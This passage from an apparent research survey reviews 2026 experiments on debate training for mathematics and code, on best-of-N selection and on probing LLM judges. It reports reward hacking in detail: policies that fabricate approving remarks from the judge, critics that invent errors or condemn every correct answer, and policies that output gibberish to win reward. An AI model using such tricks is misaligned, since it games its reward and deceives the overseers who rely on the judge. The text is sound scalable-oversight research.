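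All three forecasts concern how well a judge labels solutions from a policy that has not yet adapted to it. Debate could help more in training than its initial advantage suggests if a judge working alone becomes easier to fool as the policy changes. Kenton and colleagues did find in 2026 that debate training reduced reward hacking, with a judge that initially solved the problems about as well as the policy.

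## Reinforcement learning on debate in mathematics

Two groups trained models to debate mathematics problems and published their results in the summer of 2026. Both found that training with a critic led to more correct answers than training on the judge's verdict alone. In Google DeepMind's runs, the critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer, but in the other group's runs, the critic learned to persuade the judge to reject correct answers.

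### The DeepMind experiments

Kenton and colleagues used a private collection of problems similar to those of the AIME, an American competition for strong school students. Each problem has a single final answer that a program can check against a reference. They trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half.

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The larger policy started slightly below that level but soon overtook it. The researchers chose this pairing to imitate a developer using one generation of models to supervise the next.

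They compared four ways of training the policy:

- With the judge alone, the policy writes a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct.
- With a critic, the judge also reads a short critique of the solution before deciding.
- With a critic and a rebuttal, the proposer also replies to the critique.
- With true answers, a program checks the final answer and there is no judge. This shows roughly how well the policy could do if the judge never made a mistake.

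The same model plays proposer and critic, with a different prompt for each role. In both roles it reasons privately before writing, and the judge and the opponent see only the final text. If the judge casts six of its eight votes for the proposer, the proposer's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25, and the two rewards always sum to 1. The judge's instructions include a warning that the critic will look for flaws even in a correct solution.

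The researchers trained several turns at once by picking one turn of each debate at random. The policy wrote the earlier turns once, then wrote several versions of the chosen turn and continued the debate from each one to a verdict. Training reinforced the versions that received higher reward. In debates with a single critique, about half of this training went to solutions and half to critiques. The researchers also cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, so debate took longer to reach its best accuracy.

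### Measuring the judge

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP be the number of correct answers that the judge accepts and FN the number of correct answers that it rejects. FP and TN are the numbers of wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. Then:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A judge that is always right scores 1, a judge that guesses scores about 0, and a judge that is always wrong scores −1. The invented example below shows how two kinds of failure affect the score. In each row, the judge sees 70 correct answers and 30 wrong ones.

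| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 84% | 0.61 |
| Fooled by the proposer | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 72% | 0.20 |
| Fooled by the critic | 20 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 49% | 0.28 |

The verdicts of the judge in the second row carry less information than those of the judge in the third, even though its accuracy is much higher. That accuracy is only two points above what a judge would get by accepting everything. MCC falls sharply in both cases, so Kenton and colleagues defined reward hacking as a fall in MCC.

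### Training with the judge alone

When the judge decided alone, its MCC fell steadily as the reward rose, and accuracy soon began to fall too. The policy had learned to add approving comments to its solutions and attribute them to the judge, or to Bob, the name its prompt gave to a critic who took no part in these runs. About 90% of solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The policy also relied on authoritative language and mathematical shortcuts, and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed.

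In one problem, a boss puts nine letters, numbered in order, on top of a secretary's pile at various times during the day, and the secretary always types the top letter. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the question is how many orders are possible for typing the remaining letters. The policy noted that any of the first seven letters might still be in the pile, assumed that letter 9 would arrive after lunch and be typed first, and answered 2⁷ = 128.

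That assumption is wrong, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or may type some of the remaining letters before it arrives. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, which gives 704 orders. After giving its answer, the policy invented a remark from Bob saying he found no flaws and one from the judge saying the logic was clean. The real judge repeated the argument and accepted the answer.

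As the solutions changed, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the judge increasingly repeated the policy's steps instead of testing them.

These tricks transferred easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the policy trained on true answers earned much less reward on held-out problems than on the training ones. The gap was small for the policy trained with the judge alone. They suggest that a judge may make the same mistakes on every problem, whereas a mathematical skill helps only with some. The policy could therefore learn a habit from a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool, and then use it everywhere.

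They also tried two simpler ways to protect the judge. In the first, the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, but the policy learned to exploit this judge even faster. In the second, the policy had to write its solution in short numbered steps. This made the solution easier to check but did not by itself make the judge harder to fool, and accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

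### Training with a critic

With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy rose for about the first 40% of training and then held steady.

| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Before rounding, accuracy was 77.30% with the true answers, 72.63% with the judge alone, and 74.74% with the judge and a critic. Debate therefore recovered 2.11 of the 4.67 points lost by using this judge instead of the true answers, or 45%.

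The 45% is rough because it divides one small difference by another. The researchers made only one run with true answers, and the lower end of the 95% interval for its peak was 75.85%. If that were the true peak, the critic would have recovered 66% of the gap. The comparison between the two kinds of judged training is firmer because it uses three runs with the judge alone and four with a critic. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

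Peak accuracy also makes training with the judge alone look better than it would be in practice. A developer needs the true answers to know when accuracy has peaked, and with those answers would not need the judge. Without them, a developer would naturally keep training while the reward rises, which with the judge alone means training well past the peak. The stable accuracy under debate is therefore a more useful result than the two extra points.

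The researchers checked when the two roles stopped improving by pitting saved versions of the proposer against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic. The critic improved over roughly the first 25% of training and the proposer over the first 40%. After that, win rates were fairly steady, and the two sides did not seem to cycle through strategies that each beat the last.

The critic's best objections were mathematical. In one debate, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. It found a lower limit for one quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach it. The critic pointed out that at this limit a cubic equation would have only one real root, but the problem required three positive roots. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the answer. In another debate, the judge checked and dismissed the critic's confused objection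 to a correct solution.

The critic also objected to trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. The default prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, while an alternative told it to present the strongest evidence against every solution. Training produced the same adversarial critic with either prompt, because the critic earned reward only when the judge voted against the proposer.

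### The critic that dominated the judge

These results depended on limiting the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to side with whoever wrote more. Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post that accuracy then collapsed.

The collapse makes sense given how the rewards work. When the critic wins nearly every debate, correct and wrong solutions both receive almost no reward, so the proposer has little to learn from. Meanwhile, training the critic keeps changing the weights the two roles share.

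The researchers therefore told the critic to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words, and reduced its reward in proportion to any excess. All three limits gave similar accuracy. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game, but accuracy stayed stable. They did not test higher limits in their main runs, so the word limit at which the critic takes over is unknown.

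The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes. It needs only one line of attack that works on the judge, while the proposer has to write a solution that survives any attack. Kenton and colleagues partly welcome this. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts, and they are willing to tolerate a critic that lies because developers would use only the proposer's first answer. In the transcripts, though, the critic fell short of a good lawyer. It raised real objections, but it also wrote in capital letters and insisted that the judge must reject a solution for its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

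The 150-word limit may be too short to explain a subtle error in a long argument. It may also be hard to choose a limit for tasks without reference answers. The researchers never used the reference answers as a reward in their debate runs, but having them made it possible to see accuracy collapse while they were still adjusting the game. A developer without answers would probably notice if a critic won every debate, but might not notice if it won somewhat too often.

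Kenton and colleagues conclude that, with current models and debate procedures, debate training will probably lead players to fool the judge unless developers restrict the players. Their main result is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because debate reduced reward hacking when the critic was suitably restricted but replaced one kind of reward hacking with another when it was not.

### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

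The researchers expected a critic to matter more when the judge could not solve the problems itself. To test this, they switched off the judge's private reasoning and told it to reply in fewer than 50 words. The policy learned to fool this judge faster than the standard one. A critique slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and a critique followed by a rebuttal slowed it further. The three setups ranked in the same order on held-out accuracy. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, adding a rebuttal had shown no benefit.

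The weakened judge with a rebuttal led to almost the same accuracy as the standard judge with only a critique. Its MCC started lower but declined at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the level, although a lower level does slow learning. If so, static tests have a serious problem, because they measure only the level.

The transcripts were less encouraging than the accuracy results. With the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question. The judge was easily swayed when the proposer could not reply. When the proposer could reply, it used capital letters and accusations of its own. The judge still focused more on the mathematics in these longer debates, and the proposer's first answers were better.

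### Players told to mislead

In another set of runs, the researchers prompted the proposer to give a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. Accuracy was much lower at first, and the proposer sometimes wrote in its solution that it was supposed to be wrong. Training soon overrode the prompt, and peak accuracy was about the same as with the normal prompt. Debate again protected the judge better than training without a critic.

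This is probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win than hiding an error. With the weakened judge and no critic, the misleading prompt even delayed reward hacking, because the policy spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore it.

The critic's instructions had a more lasting effect. The researchers prompted it to push the weakened judge towards the wrong verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. At first its critiques were vague and often missed obvious errors. Later in training it frequently invented arithmetic errors, which the judge accepted as real. Accuracy still peaked at about the same level as with an honest prompt, although the judge performed worse.

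These runs are a mild test of misalignment because the model is only following an instruction to mislead. It has no goal of its own to protect, and training rewards it for ignoring the instruction. A model that had learned to mislead people during earlier training might be harder to change. Kenton and colleagues leave that test to future work.

### A critic that rejects correct answers

Wells and colleagues published a smaller experiment in July 2026, a month before the DeepMind paper. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, to debate the harder problems in MATH, a widely used set of competition questions. The main judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. They compared training on true answers, training on the judge's verdict alone, and two forms of debate. The shorter form had one critique, and the longer one added a reply from the proposer and a second turn for the critic.

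With the weak judge, proposal accuracy rose under every method. As the researchers had hoped, both forms of debate ended with accuracy between that of training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. But in the longer form, the judge's agreement with the truth fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

The critic had learned to condemn every solution, whatever its quality, in harsh, emotive language. In the longer debates it also learned to agree with the proposer at first, then declare the solution wrong in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues blame the debate rules, which always reward the critic when a solution is rejected and give it the last word.

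The researchers also used a copy of the untrained policy as the judge. It classified solutions almost perfectly at the start, and with this judge all the training methods gave similar accuracy. Despite its initial accuracy, the judge also began to reject correct solutions, though more slowly and less often.

Accuracy can keep rising with such a harsh judge as long as correct solutions still receive more reward on average than wrong ones, but the training signal becomes scarce if the critic improves further. Wells and colleagues compared solutions to each problem in groups of eight. If all eight are correct and the judge accepts each with a probability of 29%, as in the last row of the invented MCC table, it will accept at least one 94% of the time. At 1% acceptance, that falls to 8%. In the remaining groups every solution is rejected, so the proposer has nothing to learn from. The collapse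 in DeepMind's unrestricted runs may be a later stage of the same process.

The July results are weaker evidence than DeepMind's. Each curve comes from a single run, so chance could explain some of the differences between methods. The researchers also spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the judge alone. The debaters' prompts included a note about seeking the truth, and the researchers did not test its effect separately.

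### Does an easy task explain the difference?

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the choice of problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of MATH, and judging and criticising its solutions was nearly as easy. They think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap the policy by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The DeepMind policy still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions.

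An easy task does give the critic fewer real errors to find. Suppose that 95% of solutions are correct and the judge is never fooled. The critic then wins only 5% of debates, and it can win more only by getting correct solutions rejected. If 70% of solutions are correct, honest criticism can win 30% of debates, so the critic has more to gain from learning to find real errors. Even then, a critic that could fool the judge every time would win more than three times as many debates.

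But DeepMind's own preliminary runs count against an easy task as the full explanation for the failure. In those runs, once the critic could write at any length, it took over even on problems that were not close to being solved. The handicap also seems to have left the Qwen policy some room to improve, since its accuracy rose during training and the methods gave different results with the weak judge.

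The length of the critiques may be a better explanation. Each speech in the July experiment could run to 768 tokens, probably three or four times the length of 150 words of English, and in the longer debates the critic spoke twice, including last. The judge's strength probably matters too. The Llama judge was much easier to sway than the Qwen judge, and DeepMind's weakened judge also became unreliable faster than the standard one. The two projects also differed in other ways, including their training algorithms, so the published results cannot separate these causes.

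Two further experiments would help separate the effect of the word limit from that of the task. One would repeat the July runs on the same easy problems with a 150-word limit. If the judge stayed reliable, the task was not the main cause of its unreliability in July. The other would repeat the runs on harder problems without the limit. Neither group has reported either experiment. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published after both sets of results, calls preventing judge exploitation an open challenge.

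Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on prover–estimator debate, in which one model breaks a claim into smaller claims and another estimates how likely each is to be true. The models barely learned. The prover's policy hardly changed and the estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%, so the experiment was a weak test of the procedure.

### Checking the forecasts from prompted debate

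The prompted results suggested, first, that debate would help little unless the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The July runs fit this prediction. Debate helped with the weak Llama judge but made no clear difference with the Qwen judge, which was the same model as the critic and already classified solutions almost perfectly.

The DeepMind runs are harder to score because Kenton and colleagues did not publish the critic's classification accuracy at the start of training. The policy was slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems at that point, so a large initial advantage seems unlikely, yet debate helped. The critic may have gained its advantage during training. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the proposer fixed and rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, which it learned to do reasonably well. When they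 instead rewarded it for leading the judge to the true verdict, it improved only slowly. Recognising an error is evidently not enough if the judge's verdicts are too noisy or too hard to change. Testing the critic before training can therefore miss an advantage that develops later, or overstate the value of one that the critic can't use to improve the judge's verdicts.

The forecast that rebuttals are unnecessary held for DeepMind's standard judge but failed for the weakened one. In prompted debates, Arcadia Alignment found that adding a rebuttal improved accuracy on two tasks and reduced it on a third, while Elasky and colleagues saw no clear benefit. Their paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, explicitly did not address the value of rebuttals in training, and that caution was justified. A prompted critic makes few deliberate bluffs, so the proposer has less to rebut,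 whereas the critic in DeepMind's runs with the weakened judge bluffed routinely. In the July runs, however, the critic spoke again after the rebuttal and used that speech to mislead the judge, so who speaks last may matter more than the number of speeches.

In training, weaker judges seem to gain more from debate, whereas the prompted studies suggested that the weakest would gain least. This is because a weak judge on its own is so easy to fool that even a flawed debate can improve on it. The Llama judge showed a benefit from debate but the Qwen judge did not, and DeepMind's weakened judge gained from a rebuttal that the standard judge did not need. The comparison is imperfect because DeepMind weakened its judge by restricting its reasoning, while the prompted studies used smaller models that may be unable to follow a critique at all. A judge that weak might still gain nothing from training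 with a critic.

Prompted debate had also suggested that a critic would mainly correct false positives. In the three code and logic pairings where debate helped, it reduced the judge's false-positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Training reversed this pattern in the July runs, where the judge came to reject many correct solutions. Michael had objected that a prompted critic who is free to agree isn't an adversary. The DeepMind runs support him, because their critic also started with instructions to confirm correct solutions, and training for reward removed that behavior.

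The prompted studies had mixed results on whether debate beats the judge alone on mathematics. Both training studies found a benefit, but in DeepMind's study most of the benefit appeared only after the judge alone had begun to fail. A prompted study measures both methods before that happens, so it can miss the main reason to use debate. Arcadia Alignment came closer to training conditions by selecting the solutions that the judge scored highest, which exposed some of the same overfitting to the judge without any training.

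Elasky and colleagues suspected from the prompted results that their judges mostly copied the critic's verdict, and the trained critics did exploit that weakness. The prompted results could not have shown how much a critic would exploit it, because prompted critics were usually wrong by mistake, while the trained ones had learned which false objections convinced the judges.

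## Best-of-N selection as a stand-in for debate training

Prompted debates predicted the results of later training runs poorly, partly because the debaters had not been optimized to win. Best-of-N selection can provide some of that optimization without changing a model's weights. If it exposes the same problems as training, researchers could use it to reject bad debate rules before starting an RL run.

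### Three kinds of inference-only experiment

The researchers who trained Qwen debaters in July 2026 sort inference-only experiments into three kinds.

The simplest kind of test measures debates before training begins, for example by checking how closely the proposer's reward tracks its accuracy. If correct solutions earn more on average, the first training steps should push the policy towards them. The July group relied mainly on such statistics and found them helpful for improving its prompts. But these statistics describe only the starting policy, and the group's critic later learned to condemn every solution.

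A second kind, which includes best-of-N, samples many outputs from the same model and gives more weight to those with high rewards. Another version multiplies each output's probability by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives the optimal policy for RL with that penalty and a fixed opponent. Researchers can gradually increase the weight on high rewards to see whether accuracy rises, levels off or falls. They can't see behavior that the starting policy almost never produces, and their estimates become noisy when the highest rewards go to rare outputs.

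In the third kind, a model reads how its earlier attempts scored and tries again, or a program searches for a prompt that raises the score. This can produce outputs that repeated sampling would almost never find. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one change to a prompt raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt adopted vocabulary the judge scored highly, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. However, a model that reads its scores learns differently from one whose weights change a little at each step. When the July group tried this approach, the debaters reasoned openly about how to persuade the judge, and the researchers doubted that RL would find the same strategies.

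These methods can disagree about the same judge. Wahi worked through an example with five possible outputs, modeling prompt optimization as a restricted way of shifting their probabilities. When the judge overrated a rare, bad output, best-of-N with thousands of draws lowered the true reward to about 0.10, while the restricted method ended at 0.60. When the judge overrated the most common output, both methods did badly. RL can also find flaws that the other methods miss. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports that, with the same number of samples, best-of-N and repeated prompting stayed close to what the initial model wrote, while RL kept finding new loopholes.

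### A tree of solutions and critiques

Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment applied the second approach to both sides of a debate in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). Their method selects a solution by how well it survives real critiques, whereas Khan and colleagues selected each argument by how well it did against a dummy reply.

1. The proposer writes N solutions to a question, and the critic writes M critiques of each.
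2. The judge reads each solution with each of its critiques and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".
3. For each solution, the critic draws m critiques and keeps the one that gives the solution the lowest score. The average score over many such choices becomes the solution's value.
4. The proposer draws n solutions and keeps the one with the highest value.
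5. The researchers calculate how often that solution is correct.

The capital letters are the sizes of the pools, and the small letters set how hard each side optimizes. The researchers can calculate steps 3 and 4 exactly, without drawing anything again. If rank 1 is the lowest value and rank N the highest, best-of-n picks the solution with rank k with this probability:

(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n

The first term is the chance that none of the n draws ranks above k, and the second is the chance that they all rank below k. The formula assumes that draws can repeat and that no two solutions tie. With 50 solutions and n = 10, the top solution has an 18% chance of selection, and the bottom 25 have a combined 0.1% chance. The critic's ranking is reversed. A single pool therefore shows the effect of many combinations of n and m.

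The made-up tree below has three solutions, each with two critiques. The last column gives each solution's value when the critic picks the better of two draws (m = 2). The critic then uses the more damaging critique three-quarters of the time, so the value of A is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.65.

| Solution | Score with no critique | Score with critique 1 | Score with critique 2 | Value, m = 1 | Value, m = 2 |
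|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| B (wrong) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| C (wrong) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

A random pick is correct one time in three. With n = 2, the proposer picks the top-ranked solution with probability 5/9, the middle one with probability 3/9 and the bottom one with probability 1/9. With no critique, the correct solution ranks last, so selection lowers accuracy from 33% to 11%. With a critic that doesn't optimize (m = 1), the correct solution ranks first and accuracy rises to 56%. With n = 10, accuracy would be almost zero without a critic and 98% with one.

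Optimizing the critic lowers all three values but leaves their order unchanged, so accuracy stays at 56%. A stronger critic helps only if it changes the order. If the two critiques of B had led to scores of 0.95 and 0.50, B would have a value of 0.73 with m = 1 and rank above A. With m = 2, its value would be 0.61 and A would rank first.

### Results on code, puzzles and proofs

In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both debaters and Qwen3.6-35B was the judge. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step). The researchers chose questions that Sonnet answered correctly in more than 5% but no more than 60% of eight attempts. Each question had 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longer debates, 20 rebuttals to each critique.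 They switched off Sonnet's reasoning so that they could generate more than 50,000 texts per question.

When the proposer optimized against the judge alone, accuracy on the ARC puzzles rose by about 20 percentage points. On LiveCodeBench, the proposer's win rate rose while its accuracy fell, and there were signs of the same problem on the Lean proofs. Adding a critic lowered the win rate and raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench and Lean, even though the critic was only prompted. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC but lowered it on Lean, where the proposer's win rate went up.

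The benefit could have come from spending more computation on each question. To test this, the researchers let the proposer think for as many tokens as the longest debate contained. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC, but the extra thinking helped more on Lean. The general pattern also appeared with other debaters and judges, and on 30 questions drawn at random from those that Sonnet sometimes solved.

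The gain from rebuttals fits one of DeepMind's results. Arcadia's judge had to answer in one word without reasoning, much like DeepMind's weakened judge, which also did better when the proposer could reply.

Optimizing the critic made no measurable difference to the proposer's accuracy on any of the three tasks. Arcadia Alignment does not treat this as proof that a prompted critic is good enough. Stronger selection puts more weight on a few solutions and critiques, which makes the estimates noisier. With 50 solutions and n = 20, for example, the top-ranked solution has a third of the weight. The method could therefore miss a small benefit or harm.

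The effect also varied by question. A more heavily optimized critic improved accuracy on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions, usually because it could work out a numerical counterexample to a wrong program. It reduced accuracy on another question because even the best critiques contained no working counterexample.

One published transcript suggests that even the successes need checking. A random walker starts at the centre of a tree with N arms, each M vertices long, and the program must find the expected number of steps until the walker has visited every vertex. The proposer guessed the formula NM(NM + N − 1), which gives the correct answer of 20 for the sample case N = M = 2. Two critiques tested it on N = 2 and M = 1, where the formula gives 6. The first critique also put the answer at 6 and found no counterexample, and the judge's score stayed at 0.59. The second put the answer at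 4 and called the formula wrong, and the score fell to zero. The correct answer is 5, so the second critique was right to reject the formula but relied on a miscalculation.

The correct answer is 5, because the first step always reaches the end of one arm, and reaching the other end then takes four more steps on average. The formula does fail here, but both critiques got the arithmetic wrong. Selection favoured the critique whose mistake happened to support the right verdict.

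Extra critiques can help in two ways, according to a follow-up comment on the post. Averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques gives a steadier estimate of each solution's quality, and this had a large effect. Picking the most damaging critique had almost no effect, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. The unoptimized critic in these experiments was much better than a single prompted critique, because each solution's value was an average over many critiques.

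### Does the critic need training?

These results seem to conflict with a finding from DeepMind. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues kept the critics' weights fixed while the proposer trained. This worked no better than training with the judge alone, and sometimes worse. They concluded that it is essential to train the critic alongside the proposer. They report this in one sentence, without numbers, so it is hard to know how large or consistent the effect was.

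An obvious difference is that RL can optimize much further than best-of-10, which is mild selection. Arcadia's researchers suggest that optimizing the critic may start to help only once the proposer has learned to exploit the prompted critic. Some of their accuracy curves were already starting to bend downwards. But if the amount of optimization were the whole explanation, DeepMind's fixed critics should have helped early in training, before the proposer learned to beat them.

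They may have had little to offer even then. DeepMind's judge could reason at length and initially solved the problems about as well as the policy, whereas Arcadia's critic was a much stronger model than its judge. Unlike a trained critic, which can become better than the judge, a fixed critic has to start out better. In DeepMind's main runs, the critic shared the proposer's weights, so it could also benefit from what the proposer learned about mathematics.

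RL also lets a policy learn a trick on one question and use it on others. Arcadia's method cannot reproduce this because it selects separately for each question. A trained critic is rewarded for exposing a trick that keeps working, such as the invented approval in DeepMind's runs with the judge alone, but a fixed critic cannot learn to do this.

The critics' instructions may also matter. Arcadia told its critic never to concede. The default prompt told DeepMind's critics to confirm correct solutions, so if the fixed critics had that prompt, they would have kept conceding whenever they found no error.

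The format of the judge's verdict is a less likely explanation. Arcadia needed its judge to answer in one word to get a finely graded score, while DeepMind averaged eight votes from a judge that reasoned first. When Arcadia repeated the LiveCodeBench experiment with a reasoning judge and eight votes, optimizing the critic still made little difference. The main change was that the proposer became more accurate when it optimized against the judge alone.

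Averaging over critiques probably explains only part of the conflict. In DeepMind's main design, each sampled solution received one critique, so the rewards were noisier than Arcadia's averages. But RL averages out random noise over many steps, so using a single critique per solution should slow learning more than it changes what the model learns.

Researchers could settle most of this by training the same proposer against the same judge with no critic, with a fixed critic and with a trained critic. They would give both critics the same prompts and word limits, repeat each run several times, and continue until the judge alone had clearly failed. They could also apply Arcadia's method to versions of the proposer saved throughout training. If optimizing the critic made no difference with early versions but helped with later ones, the conflict would come from how far the proposer had adapted.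 If it never helped in selection but a trained critic still did better in RL, learning across questions would be the more likely cause.

Theory does not settle whether the critic should be an opponent. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows that competing debaters can be worse for learning than cooperating ones. It also finds that errors in the judge's feedback can reduce accuracy disproportionately, which would affect debates with either kind of critic.

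### Necessary but not sufficient

Arcadia Alignment claims that good results under selection are necessary but not sufficient for a debate procedure to work in RL.

The second part of the claim is well supported. In DeepMind's preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic learned to win almost every debate and accuracy collapsed. Arcadia's critics could write up to three paragraphs, yet choosing the best of ten critiques gave no sign of a similar collapse. So a procedure can look safe under best-of-N selection and still fail in training.

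The first part is harder to defend, because RL can succeed where selection shows no benefit, such as when the starting policy almost never writes a good answer. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that best-of-N would need about a million samples to match what RL achieved within 1,000 steps on its task. Arcadia's researchers excluded questions that Sonnet almost never solved, so their results provide little evidence about this case.

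Mild selection might also stop before the judge alone begins to fail, and most of debate's advantage in DeepMind's runs appeared once that happened. Twenty-eight questions are too few to reliably detect even DeepMind's gain of about two percentage points in peak accuracy.

Best-of-N selection and a small RL step can even change accuracy in opposite directions, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, while RL usually uses their size as well. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of six solutions. Three are correct and score 1.0, 0.2 and 0.1, while the three wrong ones score 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4. The correct solutions have the higher average, so a small RL step increases accuracy. But two of them have the lowest scores, so best-of-2 reduces accuracy from 50% to 42%. With enough draws, best-of-N also increases accuracy, because the top-scoring solution is correct.

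Arcadia's researchers also anticipate the objection that best-of-N uses about as many samples as a single RL step, and nobody trains for only one step. They reply that one RL step changes a policy only slightly, whereas selection raised the proposer's win rate by more than 20 points and sometimes went far enough to reduce accuracy. They add that Gao and colleagues got similar curves for best-of-N and RL when they plotted true quality against the judge's score. They therefore expect the slope of such a curve to carry over to training better than its height, but acknowledge the comparison is less clear with two players.

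A weaker version of their claim seems reasonable. If accuracy falls under mild selection, the judge must be overrating wrong answers that the policy already writes fairly often. The policy would produce those answers from the start of RL, so a fall in accuracy is a serious warning. If accuracy merely fails to rise, that is only weak evidence against a procedure. If this is right, the Lean results predict that training with a rebuttal would do worse than training with a critique alone. Nobody seems to have tested this.

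Arcadia's researchers plan to compare their method with full training runs, but no such comparison seems to have appeared yet. *SimHack* (2026) does compare its forecasts with full training runs, but for reward hacking in coding rather than for debate. Unlike Arcadia's method, it needs a few reference RL runs, which it uses to predict when hacking will begin under different training settings. Its median error was 11.3% of the actual onset time, and its ranking of the settings correlated with the actual ranking at 0.85.

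## Predicting which flaw of an LLM judge a model will exploit

Static probes test whether a judge accepts worthless answers, and they can find flaws that best-of-N selection misses. They often find several flaws in the same judge, so a developer needs to know which, if any, a policy will exploit in training.

### A judge that failed the probes but survived training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied judges that check a policy's final answer to a mathematics problem against a reference answer. Hand-written rules almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject about 14% of correct ones, for example when the policy writes 45° and the reference is π/4. Huang and colleagues therefore had a language model recheck the answers that the rules rejected. The models they tried included DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and a version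 of it that they had fine-tuned on about 20,000 verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's.

The researchers used each judge to train Qwen2.5-7B. They also tested the judges with 13 kinds of worthless answer, three of which appear in the table.

| | Original judge | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on rechecked answers | 68% | 73% |
| Recall on rechecked answers | 49% | 62% |
| Accepts answers made only of symbols | 24% | 30% |
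| Accepts gibberish | 21% | 11% |
| Accepts bare claims to be correct | 22% | 35% |
| Policy's best average score on six benchmarks | 57.3 | 55.6 |
| Reward hacking | None seen | From about step 450 |

With the original judge, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts throughout training, and the policy scored 2.3 points higher than one trained with the rules alone. With the fine-tuned judge, the reward suddenly rose while GPT-4o's verdicts became less favorable. The policy had learned to write a single symbol or a long stretch of gibberish instead of an answer. This also happened after about 400 steps on a second mathematics dataset and about 200 on a general science one.

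Neither accuracy nor the probes would have predicted this difference. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate, and the original judge also failed many probes, accepting gibberish twice as often as the fine-tuned judge did. Huang and colleagues suggested that their policy was not strong enough to exploit the original judge's flaws.

The probes were useful for a third judge, xVerify-3B, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first. It accepted at most about 1% of the main kinds of worthless answer, and the policy did not learn to exploit it. A judge that passes such probes may well be safe from those particular answers, but failing them does little to predict what will happen in training.

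### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues base their forecast on both the policy and the judge. For each pattern (a kind of worthless answer), they multiply how often the policy writes it before training by the judge's false-positive rate. They call this product "exposure" and usually state it as the expected number of rewards per training step.

Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step, as in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. If it writes one pattern 2% of the time and the judge accepts that pattern 60% of the time, the pattern earns 256 × 0.02 × 0.60 ≈ 3.1 rewards per step. If it writes a second pattern 1% of the time and the judge accepts that one 90% of the time, the second pattern earns 256 × 0.01 × 0.90 ≈ 2.3. The first pattern earns rewards faster even though the judge accepts it less often. Each reward also makes the policy write the pattern more often, so an early lead tends to grow.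 Lyu and colleagues therefore predicted that a policy would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure.

### Raising propensity on purpose

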